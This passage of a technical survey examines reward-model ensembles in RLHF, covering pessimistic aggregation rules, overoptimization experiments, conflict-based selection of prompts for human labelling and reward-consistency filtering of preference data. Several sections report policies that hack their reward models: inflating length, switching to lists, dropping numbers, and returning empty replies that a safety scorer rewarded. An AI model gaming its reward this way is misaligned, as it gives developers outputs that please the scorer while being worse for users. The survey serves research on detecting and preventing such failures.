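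$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}.$$

Write $q_i$ for the probability the adversary gives to score $r_i$. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives $q_i \propto e^{-r_i/\beta}$, so low scores gain weight. The logarithm of $q_i$ relative to its starting value $1/K$ is then $-r_i/\beta$ minus the logarithm of the average of $e^{-r_j/\beta}$. On substitution the expected reward cancels, which leaves

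$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

This is the entropic value that DARC applies to ratings, with $\alpha = 1/\beta$, so it has the same two limits: the mean when $\beta$ is so large that the adversary can't afford to move, and the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. Between these limits, the formula expands into

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

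where $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided the scores are. Stopping after the variance gives the uncertainty-weighted rule, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For response B, the full formula and the shortened version compare as follows.

| $\beta$ | Full formula | Mean and variance only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | −17.53 |

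The derivation shows what each rule assumes. Averaging assumes that uncertainty about the reward can be ignored. The minimum assumes that the reward models could be arbitrarily wrong, and it discards everything except the lowest score. The variance penalty is exact if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, which B's scores clearly do not. With $\beta = 1$ it gives B a value of 0.23, which is lower than all three models' scores, and Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over those scores could justify such a value. The penalty is also the same whether one model gives a high score and two give low scores or the other way round.

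Hahami and colleagues propose using the KL coefficient from policy training as $\beta$, so that developers don't have to tune $\lambda$. This default can be severe. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in many of their runs, which would imply $\lambda = 50$, but they set $\lambda$ to 0.5 or 0.1. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two uses of $\beta$ are conceptually separate, and a further constant could adjust the amount of caution. Their formula lowers rewards under uncertainty because they chose to guard against an adversary. A Bayesian argument in the same paper leads to the formula with its signs reversed, which raises B to 2.62 at $\beta = 5$.

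The pessimistic value always lies between the lowest score and the mean. For C, that is between 3.9 and 4.0, so no choice of $\beta$ could rank C below A.

### From synthetic labels to human preferences

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a setup that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used to study overoptimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the true quality falls. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement. It labels pairs of responses to train smaller proxy models, then scores the responses produced by optimising against those proxies. Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and main proxies with 44 million. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on identical data with different seeds. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

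The experiments used two optimization methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, all three rules ended about 30% above the average single-model result on clean labels, and up to 75% above it on noisy ones. Averaging still overoptimized on noisy labels, while the two cautious rules did not. With PPO and no KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 stopped it, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

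The spread of scores during PPO supports the explanation that training pushes the policy toward responses like B. On noisy labels, the variance across the five models grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty.

The percentage gains are harder to interpret than win rates because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. On noisy labels, the gold model scored the response from PPO with the variance penalty above one from a single-model run 63% of the time. With best-of-n, all three rules had win rates of around 58%. Sample answers suggest that the gold model could not detect every error. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on one reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided the repetition but placed the airport 70 miles east of the city,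 when it is about 14 miles south.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned every copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs, but they diverged on responses selected by optimisation. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they did not. Accuracy on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to how reward models will behave once a policy optimises against them.

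The researchers compared ensembles of five models from one pretraining run with ensembles from five different runs. The table gives results for the largest models under best-of-n, with 64 samples for summaries and 32 for dialogue. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen response above one from the starting policy.

| Reward signal | Summaries | Dialogue |
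|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining run, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Same pretraining run, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining runs, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining runs, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Using reward models from different pretraining runs helped more than taking the minimum score. The cautious rules slightly beat the mean only for summaries, mostly with the smallest reward models. The results don't fit well with the claim that the minimum suffers when ensembles are small or correlated, although Hahami and colleagues cite them as evidence for it. Every ensemble had five members, and with the largest models, shown in the table, the minimum fell further behind the mean in the more diverse ensembles. Diversity pulls the lowest score further below the average, so a rule that relies only on the lowest score loses more.

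Under RLHF, even diverse ensembles didn't prevent overoptimization. With the smallest reward models on dialogue, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the evaluator's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for single models, from 1.50 to 0.04 for averaged ensembles with shared pretraining, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for averaged ensembles with separate pretraining. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could make the same mistakes. A prompted language model without that training found more reward hacking.

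Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for real cases like C and found five. In dialogue, about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, but after training on an ensemble roughly half were. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. In each case all the reward models rewarded the change, so combining them did not help. Ensembles tend to register uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples in their training data. Optimisation moves the policy far from that data, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

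The different labels probably explain much of the gap between the two papers. Coste and colleagues' labels came from the gold model itself, with some flipped at random. Human labels can contain consistent tastes, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every reward model can learn and exaggerate those tastes.

### Cheaper ensembles and later tests

Separate pretraining runs take a lot of compute, and even a fine-tuned ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a model with one shared body and three small output layers, each giving its own score. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, gold reward showed the familiar rise and fall with a single reward model, and the three-output version largely avoided the fall. The paper stops at three outputs,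 citing Coste and colleagues as having found no gain from more, although they reported a noticeable gap between three ensemble members and four. All three outputs depend on the same internal representation, so they have less room to differ than separate models.

Weight averaging takes even less compute to run. Developers fine-tune several reward models and average their parameters, so they store only one model and compute only one score. Without separate scores, they can no longer take a minimum, penalise variance or notice a response like B. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that work on weight averaging had covered only models with the same pretraining, while in their own experiments diversity in pretraining helped most.

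*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) keeps the mean score and changes the KL penalty. It multiplies each response's penalty by the variance of its scores, so the policy incurs a larger penalty for moving towards responses on which the reward models disagree. In the example, B's variance is about 590 times A's. But C's variance is as small as A's, so the policy can move towards C with almost no penalty, whereas a standard KL penalty would hold it back.

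Their theory assumes that reward errors are independent across responses and normally distributed with a mean of zero. In a simulation with three possible responses, optimising noisy scores left the policy worse than its starting point 39% of the time, and using the variances cut this to 0.15%. In the language-model tests, for each pairing of policy and reward source, the researchers trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-weighted penalty. The true rewards varied less across the variance-weighted policies, but low variation alone is weak evidence of quality because policies that barely moved from their starting point would also give consistent results. In some tests, a prompted language model supplied a range of scores and the researchers defined the true reward as the midpoint of that range, so a bias in the scorer could not have shown up.

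Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, offer a theoretical case for averaging reward models. They prove that an imperfect reward model does more damage when its error is larger or the KL penalty is weaker. They also prove that, under what they call mild assumptions, averaging $n$ reward models shrinks the gap between the result and the ideal at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as many models would halve it. Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share, however many there are.

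### Why agreement is weak evidence

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much error averaging removes and how much of the rest disagreement can reveal. They write the score from reward model $j$ as

$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j,$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b_j$ is an offset that is the same for every response to the prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that varies between responses. The offset can't change which response scores highest. The varying error can. If the $J$ models' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error in their mean score has variance

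$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With four models and a correlation of 0.5, this is $0.625\,\sigma^2$, the same as for 1.6 independent models. Adding models with the same correlation can never bring it below $0.5\,\sigma^2$, which two independent models would achieve. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance across the models' scores when they share the same offset, is

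$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

The two expressions add up to $\sigma^2$, so if each model's error stays the same size, less disagreement means more error remains in the average. Four models with uncorrelated errors have a disagreement of $0.75\,\sigma^2$ and a remaining error of $0.25\,\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.9, disagreement falls to $0.075\,\sigma^2$ and the remaining error rises to $0.925\,\sigma^2$. A developer who saw only the scores might well trust the second ensemble more.

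Analyzing the scores alone cannot solve this, because adding any amount $h$ to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged. C's scores could come from a response worth 4.0 that all three models score correctly, or from one worth 0.5 that they all overrate by 3.5. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors arise.

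Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much damage a search can do. Suppose the policy generates $K$ responses and the ensemble's mean score decides which to keep. If the tails of the errors are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the kept response's score exceeds its true quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

on average, apart from the constant offset. Here $v$ is a bound on the spread of the mean's error, equal to its variance in the normal case. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best response available, is at most twice as large. With four models, $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and 32 responses, the bound on the excess is about 2.08. An unlimited number of equally correlated models would lower it to 1.86, and so would generating 16 responses instead of 32. The result extends to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved as the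 search proceeds. Policy training can break that condition by moving to responses for which the reward models are badly calibrated.

The paper's analysis also applies to experiments that use a gold model, a stronger scorer against which researchers measure each reward model's error. If they use only one gold model, its random error enters every measurement and looks like an error the whole ensemble shares. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one noisy scorer gave an estimate of 1.626, while comparing measurements from two scorers with independent errors gave 0.623. Real scorers may not have independent errors or even score similarly. Two reward models held out of the ensembles had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. An experiment with open-ended prompts could therefore reach a different conclusion with a different gold model.

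Afrin and Shihab tested five real reward models from three families and found that a group of four was worth about 1.5 independent ones. They then compared six ways of combining all five on mathematics problems with checkable answers. A small language model had produced 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, with at least one correct answer for 44 of them. The single reward model that looked best beforehand selected a correct answer on 9 problems, and the plain mean did so on 12. The minimum, a penalty for disagreement and weights based on error covariance each reached 13. None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable, but with correct answers available for so few problems, the test could have missed a modest advantage for any of the rules. Using all five models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% interval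 0.3 to 5.8) and had a clearer effect on how far the scores overstated quality.

The paper also tests whether disagreement can identify useful training prompts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with three rounds of DPO, using either high-disagreement prompts or the same number of random prompts. The ensemble's mean score supplied the preference labels for both sets. Over three training seeds, selection by disagreement raised the score from a separate reward model by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The mean gain was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the experiment does not establish a benefit or rule out a useful one. Even a clear gain would have been hard to attribute to disagreement, because the researchers did not run their planned comparisons with prompts matched for length or initial score. The same ensemble was also used to select the prompts and label the preferences,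 so any error its members shared could carry over into the labels.

### Looking for failures on purpose

The rules so far reduce the reward for a response like B only after the policy produces it. In adversarial training of reward models, developers search for such responses in advance by training a second language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. They treat these as probable errors, pair each with an ordinary response marked as preferred, and retrain the reward model on the new pairs. The retrained model will have weaknesses of its own, so they can repeat the search. In the example, a pair that marks A as better than B would teach the first model to score B below 5.0. If the correction works, developers can train the policy on the corrected score without a permanent penalty for disagreement.

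This assumes that the low score is correct. If B is excellent, retraining teaches the mistake to the only model that had scored it correctly, so a person or an automatic checker needs to inspect at least some of the new pairs. The method is also unlikely to find C, because a search for disagreement moves away from responses that every model overrates. The cautious rules miss those responses too. Judging by Eisenstein and colleagues' results, a second reward model from a different pretraining run should expose more errors than one from the same run.

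Another adversarial approach leaves the reward models unchanged and trains the policy against the worst reward function in a calculated range of plausible ones. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such a range accounts only for uncertainty from the limited number of preference pairs and omits uncertainty from pretraining.

### What caution costs

We assumed in the example that B was bad, but its scores alone don't show this. The first model may have scored B too high, or it may have been the only one to score an unusual and excellent response correctly. Suppose B is worth 5.0 if the first model is right and 0.8, the average of the other two scores, if it is wrong. B is then the better choice on average whenever the first model has more than about a 29% chance of being right. Taking the plain mean is equivalent to setting that chance at one in three. Taking the minimum means rejecting B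 even if the first model is right half the time.

Reward models have the least training data on unusual responses. They may disagree about a proof that uses an unfamiliar method, or a joke in an odd form, only because the preference pairs contained nothing like it. Penalizing that disagreement teaches the policy to produce fewer such responses, so people have fewer chances to notice good ones in its samples. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed throughout policy training, so their experiments could not show whether new labels would have corrected this.

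The minimum rule tends to sacrifice more performance as the ensemble grows, because adding a model can lower the minimum but never raise it. Coste and colleagues warn that the rule can hurt performance, and in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiments it did worse than the mean at every model size. Pessimistic scoring had a similar drawback in Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak experiments. Banerjee and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which ordinary optimisation can achieve higher reward when the estimated rewards are close to the true ones.

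The right amount of caution therefore depends on how much harm a bad response could do. If B might contain a dangerous dose of medicine, rejecting it is reasonable even if it is just as likely to be an excellent answer. If B is a poem, a bad one would do little harm, and a strong penalty for disagreement would mostly make the poems more alike.

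## Can disagreement show where human feedback is needed?

Averaging or penalising scores lets training continue, but it doesn't show whether a doubtful score was right. A person could often tell by reading the response. Human labels are expensive, so developers need a way to choose which responses people should read, a problem known as active learning. An obvious approach is to ask people about the cases on which the models disagree.

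*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu et al., AAAI proceedings, March 2026) applies this idea without an ensemble. The method compares one reward model's scores with the probabilities that the base policy assigns to its own responses. Any RLHF run already has both models, so the comparison requires little computation beyond sampling and scoring.

### Complementary knowledge and shared ignorance

The base policy and the reward model usually learn from different data, and Liu and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a way to combine what the two have learned. The models' knowledge may be complementary, with only one of them trained on relevant examples. If neither was, Liu and colleagues call this shared ignorance, and they argue that strong conflicts are often a sign of it.

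One of the paper's examples is a prompt about tricking people into military training and then sending them to war without their consent. The base policy gave a relatively high probability to a response that advised explaining the dangers to recruits and getting their consent. The reward model scored this response −3.69, although the paper classes the response as harmless. Neither model's training had covered the prompt's harm category, "endangering national security".

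How much a human label helps depends on which model, if either, is right. If the reward model is right, ordinary training would have moved the policy in the right direction anyway. If the policy is right, a label can stop training from undoing something the policy already did well. If neither is right, a label adds information that both lacked. The size of the conflict doesn't show which case applies, so some labels will go to prompts that didn't need them.

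### Measuring the conflict and choosing prompts

Written as a formula, the Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) for response $y_i$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{PACS}(x,y_i) = \left|\frac{r(x,y_i)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log\pi(y_i \mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|,$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over the sampled responses, and $\mu_\pi$ and $\sigma_\pi$ are the same for the log-probabilities. Suppose the policy gives four responses, and the reward model ranks them in exactly the opposite order from the policy.

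| Response | Reward | Log-probability | Standardised reward | Standardised log-probability | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −40 | 1.34 | −1.34 | 2.68 |
| B | 1 | −30 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.89 |
| C | 0 | −20 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| D | −1 | −10 | −1.34 | 1.34 | 2.68 |

The other measure, Kendall's tau, covers the whole prompt. All six pairs are in opposite order, so tau is −1, the lowest possible value.

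The average PACS over a prompt measures much the same thing as tau. The mean squared difference between two standardised lists is $2(1-c)$, where $c$ is their correlation, so the average PACS is at most $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ and never exceeds 2. An average above 1.6, the strictest threshold in the paper's main results, requires a correlation below about −0.28. The four responses described above have an average PACS of 1.79, so they would pass this threshold.

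Liu and colleagues use both measures in an algorithm called Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling (SHF-CAS):

1. Sample several responses to each training prompt from the base policy, and compute tau.
2. If tau is below a threshold, compute PACS for each response. If the average exceeds a second threshold, $\delta$, select the prompt with all its responses.
3. If the selection exceeds the labelling budget, keep the examples with the highest average PACS.
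4. Collect feedback on the selected responses and fine-tune the reward model on it.
5. Train the policy with the refined reward model on the full set of prompts.
6. Repeat with the new policy and reward model until no prompt qualifies, the budget runs out or the process reaches a set number of rounds.

Because selection depends on averages, the algorithm can miss a single response that exploits the reward model. For example, suppose eight responses have evenly spaced rewards and log-probabilities. The least likely response is an exploit with the highest reward, and the two models rank the other seven in the same order. The exploit has a PACS of about 3.1, but the average is only 0.76 and tau is +0.5. None of the thresholds in the main results would select this prompt, although policy training would push towards the exploit. Selecting individual responses by PACS would catch the exploit.

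### What conflict-based selection achieved

Liu and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained on only part of the data. For safety, they fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the base policy, on examples from 7 of the 19 harm categories in a public dataset. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia reward model on 8 categories, one of which was also used for the policy. For helpfulness, they trained each model on 30% of another dataset, with a 10% overlap in prompts.

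The feedback came from a stronger reward model in one version and from GPT-4o in the other, rather than from people. The most important comparison is with random selection, which used the same number of examples as SHF-CAS at each threshold. The table shows the average score from the gold reward model after training. Lower is safer on the safety scale, and higher is better on the helpfulness scale.

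| Task and threshold $\delta$ | Random, reward-model feedback | SHF-CAS, reward-model feedback | Random, GPT-4o feedback | SHF-CAS, GPT-4o feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 | 2.04 | 1.31 |
| Safety, 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 | 1.89 | 1.21 |
| Safety, 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 | −1.46 | −3.53 |
| Helpfulness, 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 | 0.24 | 2.35 |
| Helpfulness, 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 | 0.56 | 2.18 |
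| Helpfulness, 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 | 1.06 | 3.31 |

SHF-CAS did better in all twelve comparisons. PPO with the original reward model and no new feedback scored 3.92 on safety and −2.32 on helpfulness, so even random feedback helped a lot.

The random-selection results are odd, however. A higher threshold selects fewer examples, and the matched random set shrinks with it, yet random selection also did best at the highest threshold. On safety with reward-model feedback, its score improved by 2.93 points between thresholds 1.5 and 1.6, more than the 2.26 points separating it from SHF-CAS at 1.6. Fewer random labels shouldn't make a model much safer, so either the results vary a lot between runs or something else changed along with the threshold. The main table has no error bars to help decide between these explanations. The helpfulness result is firmer because the gap is about two points at every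 threshold and the random scores move by less than one point.

Liu and colleagues also report PACS and tau after training, but some of these values are inconsistent. With reward-model feedback and a threshold of 1.4, the safety policy has an average PACS of 0.0003 and a tau of 0.0019. A PACS that low would mean that log-probabilities and rewards matched almost perfectly, so tau should be close to 1. The gold scores are therefore a better basis for judging the method.

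Even those scores depend on the choice of judge. The reward model that supplied the feedback also graded the results, so a policy could score higher by fitting that model's preferences. Results were similar with GPT-4o feedback, which makes this less worrying. But neither source of feedback reproduces the fatigue or disagreement of annotators in a real labelling project.

The main test also assumed an unlimited budget and ran only one round. It therefore never used the rule for ranking examples when labels are scarce, even though scarce labels are the reason for selecting examples.

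### Length and shared mistakes

The effect of length on log-probability, described earlier, could explain the whole conflict in the worked example. If every token lowers a response's log-probability by 1, A has 40 tokens, B 30, C 20 and D 10. All four responses then have the same log-probability per token. The reward model is just scoring longer answers higher, but SHF-CAS would still select the prompt.

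The reward model might even be right. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) built reward functions from simple, readable features and found that matching a gold reward required sufficiently long, relevant answers to open-ended questions. If so, labels on prompts like the example could mostly confirm that people prefer the fuller answer. One way to check for the effect of length would be to divide log-probability by length. Another would be to divide the policy's probability by a reference policy's, as DPO does, which would cancel much of the effect. For the base policy, the reference could be the pretrained model before fine-tuning.

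Changing the scale can't help with errors on which the policy and the reward model agree. If both favour a confident but false medical claim, the conflict is low and SHF-CAS never selects the claim for human feedback. The two models can either agree or conflict when both lack the relevant knowledge, so a rule that selects only conflicts will miss some of these cases.

### Other tests of selective labelling

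Earlier evidence on using disagreement to choose what to label was discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles on human comparisons of summaries. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one for labelling, up to a total of 4,096. They tried choosing the comparison with the least certain prediction, the one on which the ensemble's predictions varied most, and the one that a randomly picked member scored highest. Over five training seeds, none of these methods was significantly better than choosing at random.

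The first rule fails because a good reward model will predict 50% when people split evenly over two summaries, and one more label is then close to a coin toss. Variation across the ensemble should instead measure what the models have yet to learn. To test this, Gleave and Irving took labels from a model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the true probability behind each label. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was only about 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. They suspect the members were too similar because all started from one pretrained model, an explanation that fits Eisenstein and colleagues' later results.

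SHF-CAS could still work under this explanation, since a policy and a reward model trained on different data should differ more than near-copies do. But Liu and colleagues built that difference into their experiment. Some developers start the reward model from the policy's own parameters, and such a pair would presumably share more mistakes. Gleave and Irving's result is also limited. It covers one task, and the algorithm could choose only among existing pairs of summaries, which may have made selection look less useful than it is.

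More recent tests have had mixed results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO, where the current policy keeps generating new pairs for labelling. It selected data using the policy's own uncertainty rather than conflict between models, first picking the prompts with the least predictable responses, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, random selection gave a higher win rate for all three policies, by 3 to 19 percentage points, although the uncertainty rule preserved slightly more accuracy on standard benchmarks. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the uncertainty rule and 9 seconds with random selection.

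Active selection seemed to help when training was fragile. With Gemma-2B and a weak reward model, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12.35 points under random selection and 0.39 points under active selection. The 12.35-point drop had a standard deviation of 14.08 over three seeds, so one or two collapsed runs may account for most of it. In another Gemma run, trained with a safety reward model, all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500 while the win rate rose above 70%. An empty reply is harmless, so a gain on a safety score like the one in Liu and colleagues' test needs a separate check that the model still answers questions.

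Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. It trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using an ensemble of small output networks to estimate how uncertain each reward was and choosing which responses to compare based on those estimates. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained by offline RLHF on 200,000. A larger reward model simulated the human choices and also judged the final policies. The tenfold reduction in labels can't be attributed to the uncertainty estimates alone, because the new method kept updating the policy and the reward model as labels arrived, while the offline version collected all its comparisons from the starting policy. The new method also changed the policy update to prevent a late collapse in performance. The projected thousandfold reduction at a million labels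 is an extrapolation.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also reports consistent gains over existing selection methods in reward-model accuracy and best-of-n sampling. Afrin and Shihab's small trial of selection by ensemble disagreement was inconclusive. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ways of estimating reward uncertainty and found that the best method depends on the case. It did not test whether better estimates lead to better policies.

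Even where disagreement does predict error, developers shouldn't spend their whole labeling budget on conflicted prompts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 prompts show a strong conflict, and the reward model is wrong on 30% of those and 10% of the rest. Labeling a conflicted prompt is three times as likely to uncover an error, but 80 of the 140 errors are among the other 800 prompts, which conflict-based selection would never choose. Labeling some randomly chosen prompts as well would find some of those errors and let developers estimate how many remain.

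## Can conflicting examples be taken out of the preference data?

Selective labelling spends money on conflicted examples. Developers can also leave those examples out and train the policy only on pairs where the objectives agree. Xu and colleagues call a preference pair reward-consistent if the preferred response scores higher on every objective:

$$r_i(x,y_w) > r_i(x,y_l) \quad \text{for every objective } i.$$

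In the fever table, B beats C and D on both helpfulness and safety. The other four pairs fail the test, including every pair with A, so the filtered data would contain no comparisons involving A, the most helpful and least safe response.

The test needs a score for each objective. By default, Xu and colleagues train one model per objective with DPO and use that model's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as the score.

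### What the proof covers

Xu and colleagues claim that a pair eases the conflict if and only if it is reward-consistent, and that training on such pairs therefore improves every objective. Their proof starts from multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which trains on the preference labels for one objective and adjusts the loss using the reward for another. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, each pair contributes the update

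$$\frac{\beta}{w_1}\,\sigma\Big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)+\frac{w_2}{w_1}\big[r_2(y_w)-r_2(y_l)\big]\Big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of the policy in training and every term depends on the prompt $x$.

The second reward appears only inside $\sigma$, which is always between 0 and 1, so it can change the size of the update but not its direction. For the fever scores with equal weights, at the start of training when the implicit rewards are zero, the pair B over C has a factor of $\sigma(0.2)$, or 0.55. A over B, as the helpfulness data would label it, has a factor of $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 0.38. MODPO gives the conflicting pair less weight but still pushes the policy from the safer response towards the less safe one. The derivation explains why MODPO favours consistent pairs, but it does not prove the much stronger claim it is meant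 to prove.

With three objectives, the "only if" part fails even for the size of the update. The expression inside $\sigma$ then contains a weighted sum of the other two reward gaps. With equal weights, a pair that wins by 0.5 on one and loses by 0.3 on the other gets a larger update than it would under plain DPO, although it isn't reward-consistent. (The appendix also drops a minus sign in this case, which would reverse the effect.)

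Training on a consistent pair also does not guarantee improvement on every objective. Suppose a policy never produces A and gives B 5% of the time, C 45% and D 50%. A small step on the pair B over C might multiply B's weight by 1.1 and divide C's by 1.1. After rescaling the probabilities to sum to one, average helpfulness falls from 0.355 to 0.350 even though the pair is consistent, because much of the probability that C loses goes to the unhelpful D. Further steps would eventually raise helpfulness.

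The proof also leaves out interactions between samples, because it analyses one pair at a time and adds up the results without comparing the gradients of different pairs. In a real network, an update for a medical question can change the answers to a legal one, and two pairs that are each consistent can still produce opposing updates to shared parameters. Methods that correct gradient conflict across a batch address that problem directly. Reward Consistency is better understood as a sensible rule of thumb, and the case for it rests on the experiments.

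### Filtering old pairs and sampling new ones

Xu and colleagues first trained a Llama-3 model on harmlessness data, which left it safe but not very helpful. They then trained it on different versions of helpfulness data. The harmless rate is the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The helpful win rate is how often a language-model judge, told to disregard harm, preferred the trained model's response to one from the same model before any preference training.

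| Helpfulness data | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| All original pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Consistent original pairs only | 90.96% | 43.35% |
| Newly sampled consistent pairs | 84.42% | 71.13% |

Training on the original data raised the win rate by 36 points and lowered the harmless rate by 34. Filtering prevented the safety loss but kept only about a fifth of the helpfulness gain. Part of the shortfall may come from having fewer examples, but the test did not include a random subset of the same size to check this. The appendix names HelpSteer2 as the source of the pairs, but the results for the original data match those the paper reports elsewhere for another dataset, UltraFeedback.

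The last row comes from Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS), which replaces the old pairs instead of just deleting some. The model generates several responses to each prompt, reward models score them on every objective, and the algorithm keeps only pairs that pass the consistency test. From these it picks the pair with the largest gap in helpfulness, or in average reward if the developers are training for all objectives at once. For the fever prompt, both rules would choose B over D. Ordinary DPO on the new pairs recovered nearly all the helpfulness gain, but harmlessness fell by six points.

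An ablation on HelpSteer2 separates the effects of the two selection rules. Choosing the pair with the largest helpfulness gap, without checking consistency, gave a harmless rate of 70.00% and a win rate of 69.56%. Choosing a consistent pair at random gave 86.73% and 55.04%. The full method gave 84.15% and 62.85%, so adding the consistency test raised the harmless rate by 14 points and lowered the win rate by about 7. That is probably a good trade-off for most assistants.

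The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 23.07%, comes from a different experiment in which the model trained on safety and helpfulness data together. The average of the harmlessness and helpfulness rates rose from 63.60% with the original data to 86.67% with RCS, with harmlessness up 40 points and helpfulness up 6. A baseline that sampled new responses and chose pairs by average reward, with no consistency test, averaged 82.04%. The test therefore accounts for 4.63 of the 23.07 percentage points, and new responses with fresh scores account for the rest.

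### More objectives, looser rules and other models

Xu and colleagues trained a model for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. When they used RCS at every stage on UltraFeedback prompts, the final model had a harmless rate of 86.34%, a win rate of 75.52% and a truthfulness score of 67.04%. Training on the original data gave 52.69%, 70.93% and 67.03%. When they used RCS only for the final stage, the harmless rate was only 62.11%, because ordinary helpfulness training had already lowered it.

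Each added objective makes the test harder to pass. If the rewards were unrelated, a pair labelled for helpfulness would also satisfy one other objective half the time, two others a quarter of the time and three others an eighth of the time. In the experiments that trained for all objectives at once, the helpful win rate under RCS was 77.01% with two objectives, 74.90% with three and 64.84% with four. The fourth was conciseness, which often conflicts with giving a full answer, so the stricter test may not be the main reason for the last drop. With four objectives, RCS still did far better than the original data on harmlessness and truthfulness, but its win rate was only half a point higher.

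Developers can relax the test by dropping the requirement for one objective. In the version with RCS only at the truthfulness stage, ignoring helpfulness raised the harmless rate from 62.11% to 72.30% and lowered the win rate from 76.14% to 72.90%. Ignoring harmlessness instead lowered the harmless rate to 55.19% and raised the win rate to 77.90%. Truthfulness barely changed in either case.

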